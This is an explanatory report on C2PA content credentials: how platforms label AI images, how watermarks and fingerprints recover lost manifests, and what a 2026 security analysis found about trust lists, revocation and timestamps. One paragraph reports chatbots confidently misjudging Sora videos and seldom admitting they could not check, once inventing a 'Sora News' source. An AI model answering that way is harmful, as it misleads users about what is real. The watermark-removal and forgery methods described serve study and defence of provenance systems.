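The two columns are not a clean before-and-after comparison. Indicator used many files from three companies, whereas Rijsbosch and colleagues used only one or two files from each of ten tools, so a single upload changes their percentages substantially.

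The September results are more informative when limited to the 11 files that had credentials. Those files accounted for 38 of the 59 uploads, and the platforms labelled 28 of those 38. X missed four of 11, and YouTube missed two of five. TikTok, which says it checks for C2PA metadata, also missed four, including both files from OpenAI. The researchers had not stripped anything before uploading, so careless handling by publishers or other users can't explain the ten misses.

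Instagram labelled all 11. In March it did not seem to read C2PA at all, so Meta has probably either started reading credentials or found another way to recognise the same files. Meta must have at least one method besides reading credentials, because Instagram also labelled an image from Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal.

### Credentials that platforms read but do not show

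Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's content authenticity work and has been a driving force behind C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read credentials but sometimes used them only internally. He expected more platforms to display them in the following months. Outsiders can't easily check for internal use, because an unlabeled upload looks the same whether the platform ignored the credential or used it privately, such as for ranking.

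Other platforms disclose the information but put it where few people will look. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts in August 2026 and recorded where any AI labels appeared. On Instagram, 60% of the labels were directly visible, as were 82% on YouTube. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away. On TikTok and X, all the labels were directly visible.

Viewers also learn much less from an AI label than from a credential. The label indicates that a machine made or altered the content, but usually not who signed it, what was edited or when. LinkedIn provides more information, according to IPTC's guidance, by showing a pin on images and videos with valid credentials that lets users see who signed them and how they were made. Google uses C2PA data to mark some YouTube videos as captured with a camera.

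These exceptions matter for the newspaper's photograph because the upload tests by Indicator, the Washington Post, and Rijsbosch and colleagues used only AI-generated files. A platform could label every one of those files correctly and still delete the photojournalist's credential without displaying it. Instagram's high score in September is encouraging for people who want to recognize ChatGPT's images, but it doesn't help a photographer show that a picture is real.

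### Signs of progress

Labelling of AI content has improved since the first tests. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of AI content in Indicator's second audit than in its first, and Google began to add credentials to its output more consistently. By March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube were labelling all the content Indicator had made with OpenAI's models. The September test suggests that Instagram caught up, and X, which offered little labelling at the start of the year, now applies some labels automatically.

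TikTok moved from general membership of C2PA to its steering committee on 27 July 2026. C2PA (2026) said that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total combines credentials, watermarks and labels from users, so it doesn't show how much the credentials contributed. Membership of the committee is weak evidence of what a company will do with its own products, as Meta AI's images show.

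The remaining technical work on reading and preserving credentials does not look especially hard for large platforms. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. Quinn's organisation campaigns for the standard, and re-signing billions of files would take longer than a day, but Cloudflare's service and TikTok's labels suggest that he is broadly right. Platforms have had little commercial reason to prioritise the work, and their main legal duties start only in 2027.

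Controlled uploads also overstate how well platforms label AI content, because the testers leave every signal in place. To study ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 from their larger collection by hand. Among the posts they had found with keywords such as "war", "police" and "politician", they identified 43 deepfakes, realistic fabricated or manipulated content that viewers could take for genuine. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, carried a platform's AI label, including labels that the creators had added themselves. The sample is small, and the researchers counted only content with clear signs of fabrication, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The creators may have removed the signals or used tools that never added any, and someone who wants to deceive people has good reason to do either.

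Platforms have responded by relying more on detection and on users' own disclosures. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that X was testing automatic detection and tagging of AI-generated posts in November 2026. On 2 December, Meta announced that it would limit the reach of realistic AI content that creators had not labelled on Instagram and Facebook. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that accounts that repeatedly break the rule will also stop being recommended to new users. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, notes that Instagram concedes its systems may sometimes be wrong and that creators can ask for a review. Meta can enforce the rule only against content it recognises as AI-generated, and a credential can't help it recognise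 a screenshot of that content.

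## Recovering lost credentials with watermarks and fingerprints

A screenshot of the demonstration photograph has no manifest, but it shows almost the same picture. If the newspaper kept a copy of the manifest, software can use the picture to find that copy. The newspaper can make this possible by hiding an identifier in the pixels as a watermark, or by storing a fingerprint of the photograph that others can search for. A fingerprint is a hash that stays similar when the picture is slightly edited.

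C2PA calls watermarks and fingerprints soft bindings. Unlike the exact hash, they should still match after the picture is resized or recompressed. The C2PA specification lets a manifest contain any number of soft bindings but forbids using one in place of the exact hash.

### The lookup step by step

Suppose the newspaper wants its credential to survive an upload. The process that C2PA describes would go like this:

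1. The publishing system embeds a watermark containing an identifier, records the identifier in the manifest, and signs. The watermark has to come first, because it changes the pixels and would otherwise break the hash.
2. The newspaper deposits a copy of the manifest in an online database, called a manifest repository, under that identifier.
3. A social platform recompresses the picture and drops the attached manifest.
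4. A reader's browser or news app runs a watermark detector on the picture and reads the identifier.
5. The browser sends the identifier and the name of the watermarking method to a repository, which returns the ID of any manifest that matches.
6. The browser fetches that manifest and displays it.

A fingerprint lookup requires no change to the picture. The newspaper computes the fingerprint before publication and stores it with the manifest, and the reader's software recomputes it from whatever copy it finds.

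Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* documents a working service that uses both methods. A developer reads the identifier with the software for TrustMark, Adobe's watermark, then sends Adobe the identifier and the picture for fingerprinting. Adobe returns a manifest ID, which the developer uses to fetch the stored manifest. The search requires an API key, an access code for developers.

Someone who managed to copy a newspaper's watermark onto a fabricated picture could make the lookup return the newspaper's genuine manifest. To guard against this, C2PA suggests storing the original picture's fingerprint in the manifest, so that software can compare it with the fingerprint of the picture being checked.

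A deposited manifest can also reveal that someone has replaced the original, as it did for the news producer in C2PA's example of the re-signed video. This is less reliable if the impostor has also replaced the watermark and registered his own manifest, because the lookup then returns the false one. C2PA relies on the reader to notice that the wrong person signed it, but a reader who has never heard of the photojournalist has no reason to notice.

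The process works best inside a single organisation, which controls every step and doesn't depend on other people's browsers. A publisher whose older programs strip manifests can watermark incoming pictures, keep the manifests in its own repository, and reattach them at the end of production.

### Who runs the databases

There is no central manifest repository. C2PA expects news organisations, watermark vendors and other companies to run their own, and its interface lets them require authorisation. C2PA also envisages separate services that software can use to find which repository holds the manifest for a given watermark.

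C2PA maintains a public list of the methods that software may use for recovery. At the end of October 2026 it had 57 entries, 48 for watermarks and nine for fingerprints. Only nine of the 57 entries, from six operators, included an address where software could look up a manifest. One of those operators, DeepMark, described its service as a demonstration that signs with test certificates. The entries for Adobe's and Microsoft's watermarks had no lookup address, even though Adobe runs the service described above. Google's SynthID was not on the list.

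A browser that relied on this list would therefore miss some of the largest companies. For now, recovery works mainly when a developer already knows which repository to query. Young and colleagues treat how to organise these repositories as an open research question, including whether to centralise them or leave them decentralised.

### Two routes to high confidence

In a January 2026 study for Microsoft, Young and colleagues worked out what a validator could determine from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed favourable conditions, in which one company generated and signed the file in a secure cloud, applied all three methods, and linked them through its databases.

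The attached manifest can match the file, fail to match it, or be absent. The watermark and fingerprint lookups each have five possible results: the lookup finds a stored manifest with a matching hash, finds one with a different hash, finds no manifest in the registry, cannot reach the service, or has no usable watermark or fingerprint. Of the 75 combinations, the study lists 60 as possible outcomes of attacks and errors, and 20 of those give high confidence.

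| Attached manifest | Combinations listed | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and its hash matches the file | 16 | 16 |
| Present, but its hash does not match | 22 | 2 |
| Absent | 22 | 2 |

The 16 combinations in the top row form the direct route. In these, the attached manifest has a valid signature from a trusted signer, and its hash matches the file, so the validator can ignore the watermark and the fingerprint. The other four combinations form the recovery route, in which the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly.

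Both routes end in an exact hash match because only that match ties the signed statements to this particular file. Developers design watermarks to survive changes, so finding one doesn't show that the file is unaltered. If a forger rewrote a placard in the demonstration photograph, the watermark might well remain readable and lead to the newspaper's genuine manifest.

A fingerprint has the same weakness. Young and colleagues note that a small alteration can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint, and that two visibly different pictures can have the same fingerprint. They conclude that fingerprinting isn't a viable way to reach high confidence, though it helps investigators who check possible matches by eye.

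The study seems stricter about fingerprints than its reasoning requires. In eight of the 40 remaining combinations, the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose exact hash matches the file, yet the study rates these as no more than possible matches. Suspicion is reasonable if the detector finds no watermark, because an exact copy of a watermarked picture should still contain it. But if the detector was unreachable, an exact match found through a fingerprint should be as good as one found through a watermark.

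Requiring an exact match also makes the recovery route much narrower. When a platform recompresses the newspaper's photograph, the watermark may survive and lead to the right manifest, but the hash no longer matches. Young and colleagues class this result as low confidence and advise against showing it to people who might trust it too much. High confidence is possible only if the program that removed the manifest changed none of the bytes covered by the hash. Even a program that leaves the pixels unchanged can break the match by deleting older metadata, such as camera settings, which C2PA advises signers to include in the hash where possible.

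For an ordinary upload, the watermark lets a fact-checker retrieve the newspaper's manifest, look at the thumbnail, and judge whether the picture in the feed is the same one. That is far better than having no credential, but a person still has to make the comparison, and most viewers won't.

### What image watermarks survive

Good watermarks now survive handling that destroys a manifest. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) tested Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in a picture, on 500 AI-generated images. The detector recovered at least 90% of the bits from every image after compression, cropping and resizing, or a simulated screenshot (shrinking, compressing and enlarging the image). The threshold for detection was 75%, so every watermark was still detectable.

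That result covers only one strong watermark under mild alteration. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration, ranging from compression and blur to regenerating the picture with an AI model and using methods researchers had proposed specifically for erasing watermarks. The most effective attack depended consistently on the type of watermark.

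Abud and colleagues also tested adding a second watermark on top of the first. Some watermarks that held up well against ordinary distortion were highly vulnerable to this. It could happen without malice, since an AI generator, an editing program and a publisher might each watermark the same picture. Young and colleagues warn that detection errors increase if companies watermark a file too many times.

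Watermarks that survive ordinary handling can still fail against deliberate removal. Young and colleagues cite 2025 research that achieved near-perfect removal with little loss of quality, and other work in which AI-based editing defeated watermarks built to resist conventional distortion. They expect that sophisticated attackers could undermine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints alike. Text watermarks are weaker still, because paraphrasing can remove them.

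*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) points out that a traditional watermark, which vouches for a source, should be hard to forge, while one that identifies AI content should be hard to remove. The newspaper needs both properties. If its watermark is easy to remove, the credential is lost again, and if it is easy to forge, someone else can put the newspaper's name on a fabrication.

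### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A watermark adds a second record of a file's origin, which can conflict with the signed manifest. Nemecek and colleagues showed this with their 500 watermarked AI images. They signed one set with manifests that disclosed the AI origin and another with manifests that described only editing by a person. Both sets had valid signatures and matching hashes, and the watermarks in both still identified the images as AI-generated.

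They then submitted an image to the public Content Credentials Verify tool. The tool reported that AI had generated the image when it carried the accurate manifest, but presented the same image as human-edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. It warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, but only because the researchers had made their own certificate. The tool reads manifests and does not look for watermarks, so it could not detect the contradiction.

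Nemecek and colleagues call such a file an authenticated fake, and they attribute it to a specification that does not oblige signers to disclose AI origin. That description is fair for programs that open an existing picture, but it is too broad, because since version 2.1 C2PA has required programs that create content to record a code for its source. An authenticated fake can arise without anyone lying. If an AI-generated picture has lost its manifest in an upload, an editing program may accurately record that it opened and cropped a file of unknown origin, while the watermark still points to the generator.

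Microsoft's analysis lists 60 combinations, but none pairs a matching manifest with a watermark that leads to a different manifest. Young and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive. Their recommended procedure stops as soon as the attached manifest validates, so a validator following it would never look for the watermark. But elsewhere in the study they suggest comparing attached manifests with stored ones to catch mismatches.

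Nemecek and colleagues propose that validators check both the manifest and the watermark, and flag any file whose watermark indicates AI but whose valid manifest doesn't disclose it. They tested this on 3,500 images, including compressed, cropped and simulated-screenshot versions, and it classified all of them correctly. They also suggest that C2PA could require programs to look for existing watermarks before signing.

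The perfect score reflects the strength of Pixel Seal more than the quality of the check, since the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection and used a single watermark. They acknowledge that a weaker watermark could disappear during editing, leaving nothing to contradict the misleading manifest. A public validator would also need access to many competing companies' detectors, and getting that access is harder than comparing two results.

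A conflict between a file's signed credentials and its watermark doesn't show which is wrong. An attacker could forge an AI watermark on a genuine photograph, and a trivial AI edit could leave one there legitimately, which also allows attacks that exploit how results are shown. Checking both is still useful because it gives an investigator a reason to look more closely at a file that would otherwise pass, but a conflict would be a poor basis for automatically labelling the file as fake.

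### Storage, false matches and public detectors

Recovery requires someone to keep the manifests for as long as anyone might want to look them up. Fingerprints take up more storage, especially for video, where a company may store a hash for each frame as well as for the audio. Young and colleagues recommend that people review possible matches, which means storing thumbnails too. They also warn that a company may be unable to move its database to a better fingerprinting method later, presumably because it would need the original files to compute the new fingerprints.

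False matches are a small problem when detecting a long watermark but could be a large one when looking up a short identifier. In an unmarked picture, each bit the detector reads should match the expected watermark about half the time. Pixel Seal's watermark has 256 bits, and at least 192 must match to reach the 75% threshold. If the bits are independent, the chance of that happening by luck is less than one in a quadrillion.

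Finding one particular manifest is more demanding, because a single wrong bit can make the identifier unusable. Designers can add error correction, as Adobe does in TrustMark, but this takes up some of the limited space in the picture. Some methods on C2PA's list use identifiers of only 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values. One of these methods, from BlockFact, derives its identifier from a hash. If such identifiers are effectively random and the operator doesn't check for duplicates, two files will probably share one by the time the database holds about 77,000 files. A fingerprint comparison could usually separate them, but the operator would have to run a second system.

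Deciding who can use the detector is harder. C2PA's process depends on readers' software finding the watermark, but a public detector also lets attackers check whether they have removed it. With enough access, they may learn how the watermark works and forge it. Young and colleagues call this an oracle attack and say that companies need further safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before they make detectors public. A company can instead restrict its detector to platforms and journalists, which makes attacks harder but leaves ordinary readers dependent on those intermediaries.

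Susser and colleagues suggest a use that avoids some of these difficulties. They compare watermarks to wastewater testing, which tracks a disease through a community without diagnosing anyone. A music service could use them to estimate how much of its catalogue is AI-generated, and a few missed or mistaken detections would matter little. The estimate would leave out music from generators that don't add watermarks, and it wouldn't help the photojournalist, who needs an answer about one picture.

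## How checking tools decide which signatures to trust

A fact-checker who recovers the newspaper's manifest, or receives the photograph with its credential intact, still needs a validator to check it. Checking whether the hashes match is mechanical. The result also depends on which certificate authorities the validator accepts and whether it detects that a certificate has become invalid since the signing.

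### The checks in order

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (C2PA, 2026) sets out the procedure. Suppose a validator receives the demonstration photograph as it left the newspaper's publishing system, with three manifests inside.

The validator first looks for the manifests in the part of the JPEG that the standard reserves for them. If it finds nothing there, it can try a web address the server sent with the picture, an address in the picture's older metadata, or a neighbouring file with the same name and the extension ".c2pa". The validator then starts with the last manifest in the set, which here is the newspaper's.

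Next the validator reads the signature on the newspaper's claim. The signature comes with the certificates of the signer and any intermediate authorities, so the validator needs its own copies of only the certificates at the top of the chain. Before following that chain, it looks for a timestamp to determine which date to check the certificates against. Suppose the newspaper's certificate runs from March 2026 to February 2027, and a timestamping authority stamped the signature in June 2026. The validator will use the June date, even years later. Without a timestamp it uses the current date, so from March 2027 it will reject the manifest. A timestamp that doesn't match the signature, or that comes from an authority the validator doesn't recognise, has the same effect as none.

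After settling the date, the validator follows the certificates up to an authority on its trust list and checks the signature with the signer's public key. It also looks for evidence that the authority has revoked the certificate. It then recomputes the hash of each assertion, checks the ingredients, and hashes the picture, except for the excluded ranges. C2PA does not fix the order of most of these steps.

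The validator reports its results as success, failure or informational codes. It normally rejects a manifest that gets a failure code, but not one that gets only informational codes. C2PA assigns an informational code when the validator skips an online revocation check, and also when a hash excludes parts of the file besides the manifest. A photograph can pass with both codes, and the reader will learn of them only if the app's designers chose to show them.

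C2PA's rules are also unclear about whether a credential can be valid if its signer is not on the trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) and the specification's own definitions allow this. However, the specification's step-by-step procedure requires validators to reject a claim if its certificate does not lead to a trust list. A programmer who followed that step literally would never report a credential as valid but untrusted.

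### Who gets onto the trust list

The C2PA Trust List names certificate authorities, and a validator that accepts an authority accepts every product that authority has certified. C2PA introduced the list in version 2.0 of the specification, in January 2024, and decided at the same time that certificates should identify hardware and software instead of people and organisations. C2PA's *FAQs* give privacy as the reason for leaving people and organisations out of the core specification.

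Before the official list was ready, an interim list determined which signers the public Verify website recognised. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, so it accepts no new entries, but existing certificates work until they expire. Validators may use both lists if they tell users which one a signer comes from. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, an undated developer guide, Verify was still using the interim list and would switch "at some point". While tools use different lists, Verify could fail to recognise a newly certified phone, and a validator using only the official list could fail to recognise an older camera that Verify accepts.

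C2PA launched its Conformance Program on 4 June 2025 to assess products that write credentials, products that check them, and certificate authorities. The maker of a camera or program now submits it for a conformance and security evaluation, and if C2PA accepts it, the maker can apply for a certificate from an authority on the official list. The maker may then have to supply further evidence, such as a cryptographic report from the device's own hardware. One listed authority, SSL.com, names the image-verification company Truepic among its customers in a press release, *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates*.

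By 14 May 2026, C2PA had certified 54 products from 31 companies. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue for certification. Very few of C2PA's thousands of members and affiliates have a certified product. The others can still read and write credentials and claim to follow the specification. C2PA advises buyers to ask these vendors for a demonstration.

A developer doesn't have to join C2PA to get a certificate, but does have to pass the evaluation, complete the legal paperwork and pay whatever the certificate authority charges. Google can manage this more easily than a volunteer who maintains a free camera app. If a photographer signs with a home-made certificate, the signature is intact but the signer isn't on any trust list. C2PA lets validators offer users a private address book of signers they have chosen to trust, but forbids developers from adding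 entries beforehand. This helps readers who already know the photographer.

The official C2PA list covers products, so IPTC keeps a separate list of verified news publishers, which includes the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Deutsche Welle, the German broadcaster WDR and Agence France-Presse. A validator using the C2PA list could establish that certified publishing software signed the demonstration photograph. To confirm that the newspaper signed it, a reader needs a validator that also uses IPTC's list. C2PA allows validators to add such lists but doesn't require it.

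### The security analysis of April 2026

On 23 April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Nine of the 11 authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). The other two are Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor, a Colorado firm, and Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency. They were not neutral at the start, since the project plan by UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group* already described the specification as vulnerable, citing earlier critics. The group also had relevant experience from formally modelling TLS, the protocol that secures web connections.

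The researchers examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the Conformance Program. They used formal protocol analysis on the specification, describing each participant (here, essentially, the signer, the timestamping authority and the validator) by the messages it sends and receives. A program then works out the essentially different ways an exchange can go when an attacker can intercept and replace messages but can't break the cryptography. The design has a flaw if the signer and the validator can both finish normally while holding different values for something they should agree on. This method can find faults that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't show how often anyone will exploit them. The researchers also altered real pictures and ran them through real validators.

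They measured C2PA against five goals, two of which they take from the specification.

| Goal | Source | What a conforming validator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | Detect tampering with the credential |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Detect changes to the protected parts of the file |
| Timestamp agreement | Added by the researchers | Agree with the signer on the timestamp |
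| Validator consistency | Added by the researchers | Reach the same verdict as other validators with the same specification version and trust lists |
| Strong file integrity | Added by the researchers | Detect a change to any part of the file |

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. They still call the underlying cryptography battle-tested, and a forger without a usable key can't change a signed claim in the newspaper's manifest unnoticed. C2PA fails its own two goals mainly because validators may accept a key that its owner has already reported as compromised, and whoever holds such a key can sign anything. It fails on strong file integrity for a different reason, which is that it deliberately permits exclusions. C2PA never promised to protect every byte, but Golaszewski and colleagues argue that it should have.

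### Revocation and the reader's privacy

A validator can use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to query an authority about whether it has revoked a particular certificate. The authority returns a signed response of good, revoked or unknown, but it also learns which certificate someone is checking, when, and from what internet address. Some devices use a new certificate for every photo so that nobody can link a photographer's pictures, and in that case the query also identifies the picture. C2PA gives this as its reason for making the online query optional.

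C2PA recommends, but does not require, that the signer fetch the certificate's revocation status when signing and store it in the manifest, a technique known as stapling. The validator then doesn't need to contact anyone to check the status. But the stapled status dates from the day of signing, so it doesn't reflect problems discovered later.

The researchers tested an AI image that Adam Horshack had got a Nikon Z6III to sign through its multiple exposure mode. Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid months after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported it as invalid, and neither tool mentioned the revocation. Even a few weeks' delay in recognizing a revocation would be too long for a picture of breaking news. The researchers' summary says the test took place "over six months" after a revocation in November 2025, but the summary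 is dated 23 April 2026, so by its own dates the gap was shorter than six months.

In response to the privacy argument, Golaszewski and colleagues hold that no provenance system can meet its security goals without checking for revocation, and that an older method, the certificate revocation list, would protect readers' privacy better. An authority publishes a list of every certificate it has withdrawn, and the validator downloads the whole list and searches it locally. The authority learns that somebody downloaded the list, but not which picture they were looking at.

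C2PA forbids signers to use certificate revocation lists. Its stated reasons are that downloading a full list from every authority takes time and that a list may be too big to put inside a manifest. These are fair objections to embedding the lists, but weaker ones to letting a validator refresh its lists overnight. Even so, the lists could grow very long if phones use a new certificate for each photo and every certificate for a phone model has to be revoked.

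The privacy argument against revocation queries is also weaker because the usual ways of checking a picture are not private. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026), a write-up of a research placement at the security firm NCC Group, reports what checking tools reveal. Websites that ask users to upload a picture receive the complete file, its provenance metadata, the user's internet address and the time of the check. Even a tool that checked pictures on the user's own computer contacted a server every minute while the session was open. An investigator who uses such a tool has already revealed more than a revocation query would, without learning whether the certificate is still valid.

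Requiring validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked would not settle every case. The Content Authenticity Initiative explains that a timestamp lets a validator accept a signature made while the certificate was valid, even if the authority has since revoked it. This makes sense when someone steals a key on a known date, because the honest signatures made before the theft are still accepted. But the Z6III's false signatures were made before any certificate was revoked. If they had carried trusted timestamps, a validator following this rule would have had reason to accept them, unless the authority backdated the revocation to the launch of the service.

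### Timestamps that change and credentials that expire

The newspaper's signature covers its claim, and the timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Anyone with the file can therefore remove or replace the timestamp, and the signature will still verify. The formal analysis identified this as a failure of agreement, because the signer and the validator could both complete their parts with different times. Golaszewski and colleagues then changed the timestamp on a real image, and the public Verify tool displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

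An honest timestamping authority limits the damage because it stamps only the current time. A replacement timestamp can therefore make a signature look newer than it is, but never older. The new timestamp is strictly true, since the signature did exist by that date, but it is a mistake to present the date as the moment of signing. Most readers would understand it that way, and passing off old footage of unrest as new is one of the most common forms of visual deception.

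C2PA's validation rules make conflicts between timestamps harder to notice. If later programs have added several timestamps for the same manifest, the validator tries them until one passes and ignores the rest. The researchers suggest putting timestamped evidence into assertions, where the signature would protect it.

Timestamps matter even more for files that people must keep for years. Arizona's Secretary of State, whose office runs the state's elections, tested C2PA in a pilot programme. One image from the pilot passed validation in January 2025, but a year later both Verify and Adobe's Inspect rejected it, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They note that US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months and lenders to keep certain financial records for 25 months.

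The Content Authenticity Initiative says validators will always consider content valid under the interim list's rules if the signer made it during the certificate's lifetime. A validator can apply this rule only if it can establish when the file was signed, which it can't do without a usable timestamp. Archive owners would do well to add missing timestamps while the certificates are still current. An ordinary voter couldn't tell from either of the Arizona image's two rejections whether the file was old or forged.

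### The parts of a file that nobody signed

Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photo's GPS coordinates in a part of the file that the hash does not cover. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photo from the phone and submitted it to ProofMode Verify, a conforming validator. The tool did not detect the change and displayed the false location.

The exclusion is reasonably meant to let people remove their location before publishing. But the newspaper removed its photographer's location without one, by redacting an assertion. If the phone had stored the coordinates in an assertion, a person could have removed them but could not have changed them without being detected. The researchers recommend another method, which uses additional signatures for redaction.

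Validators could also reduce the harm without waiting for phones to change. C2PA already requires them to issue an informational code when a hash has extra exclusions. If a tool detects that the coordinates are unprotected, its developers have little excuse for showing them beside verified facts, since the city where a demonstration was photographed may matter as much as anything in the frame.

### Why validators disagree

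Tools also gave different verdicts on media other than the Nikon picture. Golaszewski and colleagues found that users could get conflicting answers about the same media, including whether AI had generated it. They blame missing information such as version numbers, rules that are too permissive, and a certification process that doesn't examine source code.

Tools can conflict in this way because the specification requires a validator to support only one version. A validator may also ignore any part of a manifest it doesn't recognise and process the rest. If the ignored part is where a generator disclosed its use of AI, one tool will report the disclosure and another won't. Pinterest had a similar problem when its software could read OpenAI's simpler manifests but not Google's.

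Smaller differences between tools were visible before the study. *More C2PA* (2025), a blog post from June of that year, shows in screenshots that two Chrome extensions accepted the same signed photograph but presented different details. A follow-up post in September, *C2PA Investigations* (2025), reported that the "inspect" button on a signed picture led to an Adobe page that didn't work. Some faults are security bugs, such as a flaw in how an Adobe product checks certificates, described in a public vulnerability notice on 11 August 2026 and listed in stack.watch's *Adobe CAI Content Credentials Improper Cert Validation Bypass* (2026). The flaw could let an attacker get past the product's safeguards if a victim opened a malicious page.

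Certification should catch inconsistent tools. C2PA says its Conformance Program holds the makers of signing and checking products accountable and guarantees interoperability. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme certified products without technical review, relied largely on what companies reported about themselves, and set no security requirements for validators. They examined version 0.1, and C2PA may have tightened the rules since. Still, the tools that disagreed about the Nikon picture in their tests were both conforming, which is evidence against the guarantee of interoperability.

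### What C2PA has changed

C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the analysis, but some changes came before it. Golaszewski and colleagues say that Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and that C2PA adopted some in version 2.3, from January 2026. That version lets a signer state which version of the specification a manifest follows, and lets an editing program record which trust list it used to check an earlier manifest. Both additions should help explain contradictory verdicts, though both are optional. C2PA also clarified how validators should handle OCSP responses, but it still lets them decide whether to make the online query and still bans revocation lists. The researchers say version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Their assessment predates version 2.5, from October.

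C2PA's public advice outside the specification was still out of date in the summer of 2026. Its deployment guide, issued on 8 July, eleven weeks after the study, recommends certified products as a way to reduce risk and defines a trusted credential without mentioning revocation. C2PA's undated *FAQs* assert that faking a credential would require breaking current cryptographic standards, but Horshack did it using only a menu function on a camera.

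The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That is sound advice for anyone who would rely on a validator's result alone. A picture editor who can call the photographer runs much less risk, and can ask about the credential along with everything else. A court or an election office often has nobody to call, and may need the answer years after the certificate has expired.

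## What viewers are shown and what they conclude

Most readers will see only the symbol or phrase that an app's designers put beside the demonstration photograph, however carefully a validator checks it. That label has to summarize the signatures, the edit history and the signer's place on a trust list, and readers may take it as a judgment of whether the demonstration happened.

### How platforms display provenance

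C2PA's design guidance for apps recommends displays that help people understand a file's history and "decide how much to trust it". An earlier version describes four levels of detail. The first is a small indicator that a credential exists, and the second is a summary of how the file reached its present state. The third adds all the relevant provenance data, and the fourth is a separate forensic tool for examining every manifest and signature. Someone viewing the newspaper's photograph might notice the indicator, tap it to learn about the crop, and leave the rest to specialists.

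The same signed image can appear with its signed record on one platform and with the uploader's word on another. Young and colleagues shared one signed AI image on several platforms and published the screenshots. LinkedIn automatically displayed the credential symbol, which opened the details when selected. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the screenshots show AI labels that appeared after the uploader had declared the image to be AI-made.

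Platforms also differ in what they disclose about why an AI label was applied. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube can indicate which signal led to a label, and that Instagram and TikTok distinguish labels the creator applied from labels the platform applied. X does neither. X and TikTok have special labels for content from their own AI tools, and Instagram recently added a label for whole accounts.

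A missing label is just as hard to compare across platforms. TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI images and video, Instagram's rule covers video but not still images, and X has no such requirement. An unlabelled photo on Instagram may therefore be AI-generated even if the person who posted it followed the platform's rules.

Some earlier gaps in labeling have closed. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reported that Instagram showed no AI labels in a web browser, so a post labeled on a phone appeared without a label on a laptop. A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the browser labels were working.

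Many people who doubt a video will ask a chatbot instead of opening a validator. In January 2026, Chomnalez and Marchl asked three chatbots two questions about each of 20 Sora videos that promoted false claims. Their report for the ratings company NewsGuard, *AI Fools Itself* (2026), found that once a free tool had removed the visible watermark, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 38 of 40 answers, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31. With the watermark in place, Gemini made no mistakes and ChatGPT few, but Grok still failed 30% of the time, once attributing a clip to a non-existent "Sora News". The chatbots seldom said that they had no means of checking. By September 2026, OpenAI had a verification tool for images and Gemini could look for SynthID, but neither helps with a picture from a generator that leaves no signal.

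### What credentials and labels do to people's judgement

In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026), Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed news previews to 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway in late 2024. Some previews had no credential. Others had only the logo, the logo with details such as the photographer and date, or a full panel that included the edits. Half the previews came from a widely trusted outlet such as BBC News and half from a less trusted one such as The Sun. Displaying provenance significantly raised people's ratings of the image's transparency and credibility, and their trust in the outlet.

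That is good news for a newspaper deciding whether to sign its pictures. But the researchers used only stock and editorial images, mostly with business stories, and wrote placeholder text where they could not verify the edits. The experiment included no fakes, so it could not test whether credentials help people tell real pictures from false ones. Participants would presumably have found a false credential just as reassuring. Adobe Research cited the experiment in August 2026 as evidence that credentials "help people determine the trustworthiness of an image", which goes further than the design allows.

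An older experiment did include deceptive media. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, had 595 people in the US and UK rate posts in a mock feed, then rate them again with C2PA-style provenance added. According to a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, the added information often lowered trust in deceptive posts, particularly when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But when people had reason to doubt the provenance information itself, some also disbelieved honest posts. An expired certificate could plausibly lead some viewers to disbelieve the newspaper's photograph in the same way.

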